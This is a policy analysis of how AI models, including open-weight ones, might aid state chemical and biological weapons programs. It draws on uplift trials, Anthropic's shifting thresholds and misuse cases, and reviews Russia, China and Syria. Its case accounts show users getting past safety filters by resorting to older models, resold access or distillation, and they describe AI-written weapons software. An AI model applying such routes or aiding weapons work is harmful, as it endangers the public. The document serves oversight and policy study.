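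The same account explains why there are no comparable trials of expert teams. The trial of beginners cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, during which four new frontier models came out. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research that could help weapons makers needs stricter oversight. OpenAI and Ginkgo's automated laboratory combined expert staff with AI, but there was no comparison team of similar experts working without it.

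### What the trials say about AI behind the frontier

The trials by Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues used models that were at the frontier in mid-2025, and the model at Los Alamos is older. As of December 2026, these results describe sub-frontier AI, which makes them more useful for judging what a state could do with a model it runs itself.

How useful open-weight models are depends on how far they trail the frontier in biology and chemistry, and there seems to be no good public measurement of that gap. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has estimated a gap of four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks. A model can be good at finding software flaws without being good at biology, so the estimate doesn't apply here. If the gap in biology is less than about fifteen months, the best open-weight models are now at least as capable as the models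 used in the trials of beginners. That seems likely, but it is an inference from the dates.

Scores on one virology test offer some further support. Experts average 0.22, while Anthropic reports 0.57 for Mythos Preview and, later, 0.56 for Mythos 5. Leading models have barely improved on this test since April, which gives other models time to catch up. But the test measures knowledge and troubleshooting on paper, so a model that matched these scores might still be worse at long projects.

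Developers of open-weight models have published little that would settle whether experts or beginners gain more. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies, including DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI, and listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, reports as its headline safety figure that the model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. This figure measures how willing the model is to help, not how useful its help would be. Refusals are also a weak protection against a government, which can modify a model once it has its own copy.

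### How Anthropic's threshold moved

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model crosses them. In March 2025, one threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By early 2026, the policy instead covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams, with new weapons able to cause far more damage than COVID-19.

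Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors produce such weapons. Two months later, the company found the wording hard to apply. It acknowledged that, under a literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already significantly helped expert teams by making them more productive. Anthropic said it had meant much greater help, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and that Mythos Preview did not meet that standard.

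In May 2026 the threshold changed again. A model now crosses it if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. With such a model, a well-resourced team could do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model was too weak at producing original ideas and recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts, but could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold either, citing poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only people with considerable expertise would catch.

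The new definition is easier to apply, but it fits some states better than others. A program that lacks a specialist would benefit greatly from a model that could replace one. An established program may already employ such specialists, so it would benefit mainly from speed, which no longer counts towards the threshold. A model below the threshold could therefore still give an established program important help, and Anthropic expects that Mythos 5 would.

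Anthropic's two thresholds also leave out some state programs, such as a trained team that wants a known agent for assassination or sabotage, the use that Cross and Carus consider more likely. The lower threshold covers known weapons but is about people with only basic technical training, while the higher one covers expert teams but only for new weapons of extraordinary destructiveness. A model that helps people with basic training would probably help the trained state team too, but Anthropic's findings don't measure by how much.

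Anthropic's precautions go further than its threshold requires. It launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, and one reason it gives for concern is that AI could speed up state weapons programs. Such blocks protect less well against a government that obtains the model itself. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting access without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model, though it did not think states were making this a priority.

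Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 assessment agreed that the model was probably below the threshold, but objected that the finding relied on a few people's subjective ratings and that no independent organisation had checked it. In the chemical ratings, for example, two of the three experts thought the model's help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third rated it zero. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, although it has published a good deal of evidence that counts against its own models.

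Other companies use different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has a "high" level for models that help people with basic training make known biological or chemical threats. Its "critical" level includes models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Because that level counts help to experts, it may suit established programs better than Anthropic's test of substitution. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) focuses on help to actors with low to medium resources, which would fit a small new program better than a large established one.

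## What have state-linked users been seen doing with AI?

Trials measure what people can do with AI when researchers give them a task, but they can't show whether people who work for governments and arms makers use AI in weapons work, or what they use it for. The fullest public evidence of such use is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It runs to 154 pages, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, and covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Six cases concern conventional weapons, and five concern biological research that could support a weapons program. Chemical weapons are not among the report's seven categories of misuse.

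The conventional cases are useful here because every weapons program needs staff, documents, supplies and parts that work together. But they are an imperfect guide, because much of the difficulty of a guided weapon lies in its software, which AI writes well, while a biological weapon may need hardly any software.

None of the eleven cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases are mostly evidence about AI somewhat behind the frontier. Some of the users, however, had the best model Anthropic offered the public at the time.

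### AI in place of engineers

A cell in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket and two sets of missiles. Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz takes it to be the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia, in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another checking it and another doing research.

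AI filled a gap in the cell's staff, but the cell had already filled other gaps itself. Anthropic says the users in its weapons development cases already had access to the hardware and knew how to work with it. The cell test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours members were asking Claude why. Getting advice that quickly can shorten the time between a failed test and a new design. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon.

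A small team in Russia used Claude Code to write the software for a swarm of attack drones. The team tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. The team's link to the state is weak. Its members claimed to have money from the defence ministry and two state funding bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this and judged that they were freelancers who did both civilian and military work. The case suggests that AI lets a few people attempt a project that would once have needed a company, though it doesn't show that they could have finished it.

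The clearest examples of AI replacing staff come from surveillance. One consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to build a phone interception system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. In China, an office that collects intelligence on religious groups used to have many teams of analysts. Anthropic reports that a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month.

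Mali's surveillance system went into service, but none of the weapons in the report is known to have done so. The most likely reason is that a surveillance system is mostly software, so a team is nearly finished once it has written the code, while a weapons team still has to build and test the weapon.

### Proposals, briefings and grant applications

Weapons programs also need documents that persuade a ministry or a manufacturer to pay for the next stage. A user in China had Claude draft a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, along with a specification and slides. After each draft, the user told Claude to play a hostile expert reviewer, then used the criticism to improve the next version. Anthropic believes the user was connected to a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to supply the navy, but could not identify the organisation.

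A large arms manufacturer already employs people who can write proposals, so AI mainly saves them time. That gets the weapon built sooner only if the engineers are waiting for approval. The mock review could be more useful to a secret program, whose staff can't show their plans to many outsiders. But a model that reviews a document it helped to write may well miss its own mistakes.

Two other users produced intelligence documents. A Chinese defence writer who led a team of three used Claude to study foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers, and to prepare briefings for senior officials. An Iran-linked user compiled information about American warships into handbooks for choosing targets. In both cases the facts were already public, and Claude helped by collecting and organising them.

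In one of the biological cases, a customer of a service that resold access to Claude used Opus 5, a recent model, to draft a complete grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and the fallback plans. The draft took about an hour, which is extremely fast for a document of this kind, but the public doesn't know whether the application was any good or whether anyone funded it.

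### Buying parts and stealing designs

A user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. Claude helped write tender documents, look for suppliers in several countries and draft price requests in three languages. Together with other software, it gathered prices for about 40 items per tender, which Anthropic says would otherwise have taken a clerk a lot of work. In their own briefings, the user described some of these purchases as a way around European trade controls.

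Not everything on the list was for weapons. One contract was to build a hospital for a National Guard unit, and Anthropic could not confirm the final customer for some orders. The case still suggests that AI also weakens export controls by making it much easier to look for a willing seller. This helps most with ordinary goods that many companies sell, and less with specialised equipment whose few makers all know what it could be used for.

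Some weapons programs steal technology they can't buy. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian intelligence gathering used AI throughout their operations, and broke into the email of at least two makers of drone parts. They also stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design, components and suppliers. Stolen files like these are explicit knowledge, and AI makes them quicker to understand. A biological program that stole another country's files would probably still struggle to use them, just as the staff at Stepnogorsk struggled to use the designers' instructions.

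### Tools that outlast a ban

A military researcher in China used Claude to build a set of about 16 connected programs for planning how to jam an enemy's radar and suppress its air defences. The researcher went through 12 versions and, partway through, changed the standard scenario to targets in Taiwan. Anthropic found links to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

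The researcher also ran a separate AI model on an internal network and connected the new programs to it. Anthropic could ban the account, but it could not remove the finished software or switch off the other model. It faced the same limit in Mali, where the interception system runs on local computers with a local model, and in Yemen, where the cell had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

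These cases complicate the comparison between frontier and sub-frontier AI. A government doesn't need permanent access to a strong model if a few months of access are enough to build tools that a weaker model can operate. How much this helps depends on the quality of the local models, which Anthropic does not assess.

How much AI adds also depends on what the program needs to fit together. The Chinese researcher was connecting software to software, where a mistake shows up quickly and is easy to correct. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that weapons programs fail to fit their parts together, but she means laboratories, plants, materials and teams of people. Nothing in the report shows AI solving that problem.

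### Five biological research projects

Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions, countries and biological agents in its five biological cases. It describes the people involved as working scientists and says it is not claiming they meant harm.

| Who used Claude | What they wanted help with | What Anthropic's filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of a research platform, including scientists with a project planned at a military institute | A grant application, and later the editing of research documents | Blocked the application but not the later editing |
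| A researcher at a credible institution | Several weeks of reading, data analysis and study planning | Limited the work to older, weaker models |
| A customer with a project at a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application | Did not block it |
| A researcher in a state-supported program | A research database and design software with stated medical aims | Largely did not interfere |
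| A researcher in a national research program | Computer design work with largely medical aims, and quarterly progress reports | Largely did not interfere |

All five projects involved trained scientists rather than beginners, and they used AI for desk work. This supports the view that desk work is the part of a program that AI speeds up, but a company that sees only its users' conversations would see little other than desk work anyway.

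In the last case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in the progress reports. This could mean that the work was secret even within the national program, or only that the researcher didn't want a foreign company to know the details. The vagueness will also make the reports less useful to anyone who later tries to revive the project from them, with or without AI.

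### The researcher who had only older models

The second case in the table is the most informative about sub-frontier AI. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two small or mid-sized models from 2025, because Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of research on its stronger models. Claude helped interpret the scientific literature, plan and prioritise experiments, analyse data and edit the results. The project was at a very early stage, but the data suggested the group probably had the biological material it needed.

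Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a more capable model would have given. If that is right, models of this level saved time for a program with trained scientists and a working laboratory but added little else.

The judgement is plausible, since it fits the modest results of the laboratory trials with models from 2025. But it is weaker evidence than a trial, because Anthropic had no similar researcher without AI to compare with and relied partly on what it already knew about the two models' abilities. The company also counts planning studies and suggesting ideas for them as clerical work, which many scientists would dispute. A busy researcher would also be unlikely to send thousands of messages to something useless. Finally, Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, because it implies that the filters worked.

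The finding is also going out of date. Sonnet 4 was withdrawn before the researcher finished, and the best open-weight models of December 2026 are probably more capable than either model in this case. The same researcher could now download one and might get considerably more than clerical help. The case is best read as a low estimate of what sub-frontier AI offers a trained scientist today.

### Thirty days of ordinary science

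Selected cases can't show how common such work is. Anthropic got a better indication by searching 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Claude's help ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself.

If "most" means more than half, at most 17 of the 35 were anything else, and possibly far fewer. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not identify the projects or say how many had dual-use potential. The search also counted only the efforts that Anthropic connected to a state institution. Still, it shows that a link to such an institution is poor evidence of weapons work by itself.

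### Whether the biological cases were weapons work

Andrew Weber, a former senior American defence official who read the report before its release, told Volz that the findings were chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He argued that AI companies should let only trusted researchers use models with such abilities, because Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also read the report early. She thought it gave real-world support to the fear that bad actors are secretly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens, and warned that they could hide behind research that looks legitimate.

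Anthropic's position is more cautious. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." He still found it concerning that a military institution was planning the research.

Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of biological defence at George Mason University, told Gounder that it is impossible to tell from these cases how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons program. He would want to know about the scientists' earlier publications, their institution and its funding, and whether other evidence pointed to an active program in that country. He noted that the diseases in the report are current public health threats, and that the American military also sponsors research on infectious diseases to protect its troops.

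The users' efforts to hide who they were could fit either reading. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons program, but scientists in a country where Claude is unavailable also have to hide their location if they simply want the best tool for their work. Another specialist, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases were compatible with the second explanation.

Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better than Weber's. The US government's definition of a biological weapons program requires approval by a country's leaders, and none of the five cases includes evidence of that. Weber relies on the claim that China is still developing biological weapons, but the US State Department said in its 2025 report only that it could not tell whether China had ended its old program.

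But Weber could be right even if every scientist in the report is sincere. Anthropic recalls that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet program believed they were doing basic or defensive work, because nobody had told them its real purpose. Scientists in a modern program organised the same way would have conversations with an AI very much like those in these five cases, so the conversations can't settle the question. They do show that trained scientists at state institutions will take some trouble to get American models, which suggests that the scientists find them better than the alternatives.

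### What other companies have reported

Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. No government seems to have published a comparable collection of cases either. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since it began reporting them in February 2024. OpenAI's 2026 reports have dealt with other kinds of misuse. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes one on fraud, influence operations and accounts linked to Chinese police, and Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes another on propaganda.

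The closest report about OpenAI's users comes from the Wall Street Journal. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the Journal's finding that hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons in the summer of 2025. Most of the questions were about poisons. Such direct questions suggest that the users were amateurs, since a scientist in a state program would have little reason to reveal the purpose of the work.

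In other cases, state-linked users have mostly used AI to do their existing jobs faster. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that accounts linked to the Chinese government asked OpenAI's models to write proposals for systems to monitor social media, much as the torpedo engineer asked Claude for a proposal. In early 2025, Google found more than 40 state-backed hacking groups using its Gemini models. According to SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*, the groups had become more productive but had gained no new capabilities.

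That finding soon became outdated. By September 2026, AI was carrying out or directing the work in most of the hacking operations that Anthropic described. A judgement that AI gives biologists mainly clerical help could also become outdated, though probably more slowly, because a hacker learns within seconds whether an attack has worked, while a biologist may wait weeks for a result.

### What Anthropic cannot see

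Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they make typical misuse look more serious than it is. They also come only from Anthropic, which sells the safeguards and restricted access it recommends. Outsiders can't check the conversations, and Anthropic is more confident about who the users were in some cases than in others.

A larger problem is that many users work with several models. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told Axios that this leaves each company with "just a glimpse" of what they are doing. In the first biological case, the research platform also sent questions to another company's model. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which model it was or whether it answered.

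When a government runs a model on its own computers, AI companies have no record of its use. The best-protected programs have the strongest reasons to work this way. The users Anthropic caught may therefore be the less careful ones, or scientists whose work was not secret enough to need such protection. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm any weapons program, but this is very weak evidence that such programs don't use AI.

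Anthropic found that two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. These customers included someone who worked with data from a Russian defence agency and a person probably affiliated with the Chinese army. A government that judged a Chinese model by using it online might therefore have been testing Claude, in which case the version it could download would be worse than it expected.

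The difference may shrink, because the same companies used Claude's answers to train their own models. Alibaba did this most, using more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic found in experiments that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology even when few of those answers are about biology. If a company releases such a model for download, a weapons program can get some of Claude's ability without going through Anthropic.

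## What does AI add to an established program such as Russia's?

Russia's program is the best documented of those that Western governments consider active. Its scientists already know most of what an AI model could tell them about their own field, so models less capable than the frontier would mainly save them time. This conclusion is less certain because some Russian institutes have lost nearly all their staff since the Soviet collapse, and an institute that has to train newcomers from old papers has much the same needs as a dormant program.

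### What Russia inherited

The Soviet biological program had a military side and a nominally civilian one. According to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the civilian side centered on Biopreparat, a state pharmaceutical agency with more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Alibek was Biopreparat's first deputy chief until 1992. Zilinskas, a historian of the program, lists military institutes in Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk in the 1980s, and a military field test site on an island that now belongs to Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

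Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the agency's work. In April 1992 President Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive research and the closure of the test sites. The decree was "not obeyed", according to a 2012 history quoted in the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program*. Britain, the United States and Russia inspected one another's sites in the 1990s, but The Geopost, a news site, reports that Russia never opened its three military institutes. Zilinskas lists the same three, which now form the defence ministry's 48th Central Research Institute.

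The fullest account of the present institutes is Dossier Center's *Ужасы нашего городка*, an investigation based on hundreds of public and leaked documents.

| Institute | Main field | What Dossier Center reports |
|---|---|---|
| 48th Institute, Yekaterinburg branch | Biology | At least 102 researchers, and a new laboratory from the late 2010s |
| 33rd Institute, Shikhany | Chemistry | About 700 staff in 2020, and eleven renovated laboratories |
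| Branch of GosNIIOKhT, a civilian institute, Shikhany | Chemistry | Unpaid wages and hunger strikes after the Soviet collapse, then dozens of vacancies in January 2026 |
| 27th Scientific Center, Moscow | Supervises the others | Lost almost its whole staff in 2006, and moved into a new complex in 2021 |
| Signal Institute, Moscow | Adapts chemicals for particular uses | Took over the 27th Center's specialists in toxic agents after 2010 |

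These figures don't measure a weapons program directly, because the 33rd Institute also makes gas masks, smoke grenades and flamethrowers, and much of its published research is defensive. According to the documents, the new laboratory in Yekaterinburg, the eleven in Shikhany and the equipment for one in Moscow cost only about $10 million together, roughly a fifth of what an American national laboratory paid Ginkgo for its automated system. Robert Petersen, a Danish biosecurity specialist, told Dossier Center that nobody knows how much of the modernisation money went to corruption.

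Reports of further rebuilding are harder to judge. According to NV's *HUR* (2026), Ukraine's military intelligence service (HUR) claims that in 2022 Russia began rebuilding a run-down laboratory complex on an island north-west of Moscow, under the same funding program as the 48th Institute. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* also found that the facility is affiliated with an institute accused of weapons work. But HUR belongs to a country at war with Russia. Euromaidan Press notes that Moscow has long made similar accusations about laboratories in Ukraine, and that international bodies rejected them.

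The U.S. State Department is more certain, saying the knowledge Russia kept has allowed it to build a "highly capable" biological program that can produce and deploy agents for a range of military purposes. In May 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on three Russian government bodies it links to chemical and biological weapons, and on four companies that support them.

### What Russia has used, and what others think it could do

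Almost all the evidence of actual use is of chemical weapons. The OPCW confirmed in 2024 that CS, a tear gas banned in combat, had been used in Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The United States had already blamed Russia.

In November 2026 the OPCW published, at Ukraine's request, a Ukrainian investigation that blames Russian troops for a tear-gas attack in September 2024, Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS* reports. The OPCW said Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, while Russia's envoy said the case rested on a fabricated social media post, according to Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. The attribution is still Ukraine's own, but 34 countries and the European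 Union found it convincing enough to urge Russia to stop, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026). Ukraine also says it has documented more than 14,000 cases, UNN's *Украина передала странам — участницам Конвенции результаты расследования применения рф химических боеприпасов* (2026) reports, but that figure comes only from Ukraine. Russia accuses Ukraine of two attacks with a choking agent in 2026, according to a Russian state media report by Aleshin (2026), *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*.

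The poisonings are the other documented use. Western governments hold Russia responsible for using Novichok, a Soviet-developed nerve agent, against Sergei Skripal in 2018 and Aleksei Navalny in 2020. Navalny died in prison in February 2024. Two years later five European governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a frog toxin, in samples from his body. In the same statement, they expressed concern that Russia did not destroy all its chemical weapons (Government of Sweden, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, 2026). Russia dismissed the finding as propaganda, according to Nation Thailand's *European allies say Navalny was poisoned by dart frog toxin* (2026).

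The claim that Russia could spread disease on a large scale rests on an intelligence assessment, without evidence comparable to that for small chemical attacks. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet program, told Dossier Center that there is no precise information on whether Russia still tests biological weapons. An estimate of what AI adds is therefore better supported for small chemical attacks than for biological attacks.

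### Why AI may add little

AI adds little for Russian specialists who need advice, because they can ask other Russian specialists. General-purpose models learn mostly from public text, and most results of Soviet weapons work are secret. The U.S. State Department says Russia has even made it a crime to disclose information about the old program. A model that a Russian institute downloads was probably trained on very little of what is in the institute's own files, so the staff would find mistakes in its answers about weapons more often than they would learn of their own mistakes from it.

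The documented attacks needed no new science. Novichok and CS are decades old, and RUSI's *Russia, Navalny and the Uses of Poison in State-Sponsored Assassinations* notes that synthetic versions of epibatidine have a long history in pharmaceutical research. The 2018 and 2020 attacks also came before the first widely used chatbots. Both targets survived even though the attackers had the support of a state's chemists, so a lack of chemical knowledge is unlikely to explain the failures.

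Secrecy limits what staff can ask an AI model. A former employee of the GosNIIOKhT branch said, "You don't know what the person sitting next to you is working on." The Insider's *We were told we were developing antidotes* gives the account of Nadezhda Zavyalova, who worked from 2012 to 2014 for a St Petersburg company that shared an address with a military institute. She had answered an advertisement for a secretary, and says she realised only years later that she had in effect worked at a military site. If someone in her position asked a model for help, she would repeat the cover story, and the model's advice would suit that story rather than the real work.

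An institute can keep its secrets from foreign companies by running an open-weight model on its own network. But if each compartment has its own copy, each copy has access only to that compartment's secrets.

The files may also be unreliable. Zavyalova says that she and her colleagues knowingly distorted results to keep their clients happy. A model that searched such records would repeat the false results, whereas a veteran who was present for the work could say which ones to ignore. Her account is one person's memory of one laboratory, but a program that punishes people for reporting bad news will tend to produce similar records.

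Equipment is another limit. Dossier Center found that the institutes relied heavily on Western instruments, and that sanctions are now forcing staff to switch to Chinese, Russian and Israeli ones or look for ways around the sanctions.

### Why AI may add more than that

All of this holds only if the experts are still there. Anyone who was thirty when Yeltsin signed his decree is now about sixty-four. No age profile of the institutes' staff is public, but what little is known about their leaders suggests an ageing workforce. A Dossier Center source says that the deputy director of Signal served near a Soviet chemical test site in the 1980s.

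An established institute can lose its people quickly. When a military academy moved from Moscow to Kostroma in 2006, almost all of the 27th Center's staff went with it, and the center had to recruit nearly from nothing. Its new head and his deputy had both worked in Shikhany until a few years earlier. Russia solved the problem by moving experienced people, as the Soviet Union did at Stepnogorsk. A model could have taught the recruits background science, but no model had the experience that the two men from Shikhany brought. Once their generation has retired, Russia will no longer have that option, and its alternative to AI will be weaker. AI may therefore add more to Russia's program over the next decade, even if the models stay the same.

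AI can also take over routine work. By the end of her first year, Zavyalova was mainly entering data, calculating figures, preparing reports and translating English papers into Russian, all of which a sub-frontier model does well. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose 100 specialists each spend 40% of their week on such tasks and AI halves that time. Their research time rises from 60% of the week to 80%, as if the institute had hired 33 more specialists working without AI. This gain shortens the program only if the specialists' research is on its critical path.

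The gain from AI would have been smaller at the laboratory where Zavyalova worked, because an assistant was cheap. She earned 22,000 rubles a month, about $700 at the time, and at first often had nothing to do. But she says the senior researchers spent most of their time writing papers, and their time is much harder to replace.

AI could also make a program harder to discover, even if it doesn't improve the weapons. A program that gives its clerical work to a model on its own network needs fewer people who might reveal what they know. Zavyalova left Russia in 2022 and later told journalists what she had seen. Pasechnik's defection did far more damage to Soviet secrecy.

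Experts can also make good use of a model's output. They catch more of its mistakes, as the trials with biologists suggest, and they can check a promising idea against earlier failures or test it in their own laboratory. This matters most in new research, where they can learn less from colleagues and archives. Leitenberg says, for example, that the Soviet Union probably never made weapons from one class of substances that the Yekaterinburg institute now studies. Civilian scientists have published a great deal that is relevant to new fields, and a model can search it.

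New research also needs the most physical testing. Russia still has a chemical testing range at Shikhany, but the main Soviet site for biological field tests is outside Russia, so AI may produce new biological ideas faster than Russia can test them.

AI probably adds little to an established program where experienced staff remain and the work resembles what they have done before. It might add more, mainly if staff have retired or the program has started new lines of research, but outsiders know very little about either.

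### Which of these gains need a frontier model

| Use | Is a sub-frontier model enough? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, reports and data entry | Yes | The time saved may not be on the critical path |
| Searching old records | Probably | Missing or falsified records, and secrecy |
| Teaching recruits general science | Mostly | Practical skill still needs practice |
| Advising veterans on familiar weapons work | Rarely, and a frontier model may not be either | The veterans know unpublished results |
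| Proposing original research | Only in part | Testing, and the weak originality of today's models |

Most of the likely gains need only a sub-frontier model, which suits a secret program because most models it can run privately are behind the frontier. Frontier models matter more for original research, but a Russian institute that sent its plans to an American company would risk exposing them. It could avoid that risk by stealing a frontier model or waiting for open-weight models to catch up. Denying Russia frontier models therefore protects mainly against new kinds of weapons and does little to stop an established program from saving time on existing ones.

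### China and the claim about toxins

China is harder to classify because the U.S. State Department can't tell whether China's old biological weapons program ever ended. The program would count as established if some of it survived, or as dormant if China kept only people and papers. China may also have kept nothing.

The State Department says that Chinese military medical institutions did toxin research in 2024 that could have weapons uses, and that China's yearly reports under the BWC leave out its research on marine toxins. The department's only remark about AI is that China "probably is capable" of using public tools for weapons-related work. The Washington Times (2025) reported this as China's military "is using" AI in the effort, although the same article quotes the original wording.

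The State Department's phrase "probably is capable" describes an ability that almost any country with trained biologists has, since the tools are public. The department does not name a tool, a project or a result, and it does not link AI to the toxin research in particular. Its suspicions about that research also predate its remark about AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* shows that the department's report on 2021 already raised concerns about Chinese work on toxins and pharmaceutical agents. Toxin research has peaceful uses, such as preventing poisoning from shellfish, though The Washington Times reports that American intelligence agencies suspect this work is a cover.

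Just before the remark about AI, the State Department says that China probably can't make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. If so, China, like Russia, can get software easily but has more trouble getting instruments. The State Department may be underestimating China, though, since Russian institutes now turn to it for some of their instruments.

If China does have an active program, AI probably adds little basic expertise to it, because China has a very large scientific workforce. But Chinese companies make some of the best open-weight models, and military researchers could use them without revealing anything to a foreign company. They might also get models that the companies have not released. China would then face less of a trade-off between secrecy and quality than Russia does. The publicly known cases of Chinese military users working with AI involve conventional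 weapons, so they don't show whether any of this happens in biology.

### What would show a real gain in capability

Cross and Carus wrote in 2025 that AI's effect on the biological threat was "untested and unproven", especially for people with little or moderate skill. Researchers have since tested whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory, but they have not tested experienced teams. In an established program, it is hard to tell whether AI has improved the program's capabilities or only sped up its paperwork.

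If AI only saves clerical time, an institute will produce more papers, reports and tenders on the same subjects, and may advertise for fewer translators and assistants. Outsiders can count both, but would learn little about weapons from either. Success in a field where the institute has never employed a specialist would be better evidence of new capability. So would a sustained fall in failed trials, or a new site repeating another's work without a visit from the original team, which Stepnogorsk could not do.

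An unfamiliar poison would not by itself show that AI had helped. Epibatidine surprised many people, but the scientific literature already described it. Even a wholly new agent could come from the better laboratories that Russia has built since the late 2010s. To isolate AI's effect, an analyst would have to compare institutes that had similar staff and equipment but began using AI at different times, and that information is secret.

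Leaked records could help more, by showing whether staff asked a model to tidy a report or to explain a failed experiment, whether its answer changed what they did next, and whether the change worked. Such a leak is possible, since Dossier Center has obtained internal documents from several institutes. A civilian trial could more safely test how much AI helps experienced teams in general. Teams at a vaccine plant would work with their usual colleagues and records, but only some would have an open-weight model. The trial would then compare how many good batches each team produced.

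## What does AI add to a dormant program such as the remains of Syria's?

A dormant program could gain more from AI than an established one, because its papers may outlast the people who knew how to use them. Syria is the clearest current example. Its chemical weapons program no longer operates, and the government that took power after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 is helping inspectors find and destroy what is left. No public evidence suggests it wants to restart the program. But former staff, stray documents or hidden materials could still reach someone who does want such weapons.

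### What is left in Syria

Assad's government declared 26 sites to the OPCW. More than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons program, according to the OPCW's May report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By then inspectors had visited more than 20 places and thought Syria might have to declare at least four of them. They had confirmed the destruction of all 27 production plants Assad admitted to, but 19 of their 26 questions about his declaration were still open. Those questions concern potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

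In early May, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with separately stored chemicals and equipment. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), published by Syria's state news agency, reports that some were of the types used in the attacks on Ghouta in 2013 and Khan Shaykhun in 2017. In June, Syria declared another production plant, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. By September, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions Syria had destroyed under OPCW supervision since 2014. The bombs belonged to a category that covers unfilled munitions, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026).

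The search is still producing finds. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reports that in early November a team identified equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons. Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, reports that a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile later that month.

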